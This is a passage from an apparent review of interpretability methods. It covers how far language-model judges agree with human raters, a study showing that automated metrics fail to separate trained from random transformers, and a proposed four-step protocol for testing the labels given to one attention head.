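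How well language model judges agree with people depends on what they are judging. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared two language model judges with two people on explanations of circuits. Kappa was 0.75 for the quality of the descriptions and 0.86 for accuracy on the task, but only 0.48 for whether a plan to validate an explanation was sound. The people also agreed less with each other on that last question. Language models may therefore be good at judging whether a sentence fits a label but poor at judging whether someone has tested the label properly.

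Automated scores seem better at ranking methods than at measuring how good one label is. In the crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues, the ranking of labelling methods based on scores from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, was mostly the same as the human ranking. One method moved from fourth place to second on ResNet-50 when the researchers used only the human ratings. The automated scores were generally higher than the human ones.

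A judge can also share the labeller's mistakes. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that a misunderstood concept, or even an unreadable code, can score well if the model that predicts activations misunderstands it in the same way. The risk is greatest when one model writes the labels and a similar one scores them. Comparing the judge's scores with people's on a sample of labels helps to detect this, but only if the people see the inputs and not just the words, as in SITH's coherence ratings.

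### Labels for a transformer that has learned nothing

A simple control is to repeat the labelling on a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens in new examples activated each feature.

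In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In smaller models, those with random weights scored lower. Scores fell to nearly chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

This last result suggests why the random models did so well. A random network still gives the word "dog" similar vectors in different sentences, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for "dog". The label "dog" is then correct and predicts new activations, but it describes structure that was already in the text, not something the model learned to compute.

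Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The researchers argue that a high average score can't establish that trained models have meaningful features, but they don't claim that trained models lack them.

No one seems to have run this control on a labelled basis for a single head, although it would be easy. With TextSpan, an analyst could randomise CLIP's image encoder, keep the text encoder, and rerun the algorithm. It would still return a list of sentences for every head. Some of these labels might predict the outputs fairly well, since a random network probably preserves simple properties such as colour. A "colours" label would then be weaker evidence of learning than a "locations" label found only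 in the trained model.

### A protocol for one head

An analyst can convincingly test one head's labels in four steps. Before starting, the analyst splits the inputs into two sets, one for choosing the labels and the other for all the measurements.

A good first step is to examine the remainder by plotting the variance explained on held-out inputs against the number of labels, next to the curve for the same number of principal components. It also helps to report the head's average output, because the variance calculation leaves it out. The next step is to replace the head's output with the labelled part alone, and separately with the average plus the remainder, and measure the model's performance each time. If the model does well with only the average and remainder, the labels have missed something important. Published methods often report a fit or an accuracy for the labelled part, but rarely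 test the remainder in this way.

The next step is to make two comparisons at the same basis size. The first runs the same selection algorithm on an equally large pool of random directions, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for TextSpan. The second keeps the real directions but shuffles their names. Shuffling doesn't change the fit, so this comparison tests only the names, using the predictions in the following step. Shuffling names within a theme is a stricter test. If "Cyprus" and "Seoul" predict a location head's coefficients equally well after being swapped, the evidence supports the label "locations" but neither specific place. The main studies of TextSpan, Head Pursuit and SITH don't appear to include a comparison with shuffled names.

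The next step is to use the labels to predict the coefficients of held-out inputs. The sample should include weak and zero coefficients, and near misses such as a horse for a "zebra" label. The predictions should be scored with correlation or another measure that passes the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, and people should check some of the judgements. Running the same procedure on a randomised model shows how much of the score depends on training. Most studies of head labels look only at the strongest examples. An exception is Kissane and colleagues' test of the "board" feature over a million tokens, but it covers only that feature.

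Finally, change one direction and leave the rest of the head alone. If the coefficient of direction $t_k$ is $\alpha_k$ on this input and $\alpha_k'$ on another real input, replace the head output $h$ with

$$h' = h + (\alpha_k' - \alpha_k)\,t_k$$

Taking the new coefficient from a real input avoids extreme values, but its combination with the other coefficients may still be unusual. The matched control is a change of the same length along another direction in the head's output space, preferably one along which the outputs vary about as much. If the label is right, changing the coefficient should affect behaviour connected with snow much more than the control does, and unrelated behaviour should stay roughly the same.

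TextSpan's Waterbirds experiment and Head Pursuit's inversions changed whole heads and used random heads as controls. SITH removed individual directions, but its control matched only the number of directions removed, not how much each one normally contributes. Removing a random direction that the head hardly ever uses has little effect, so it is a weak control.
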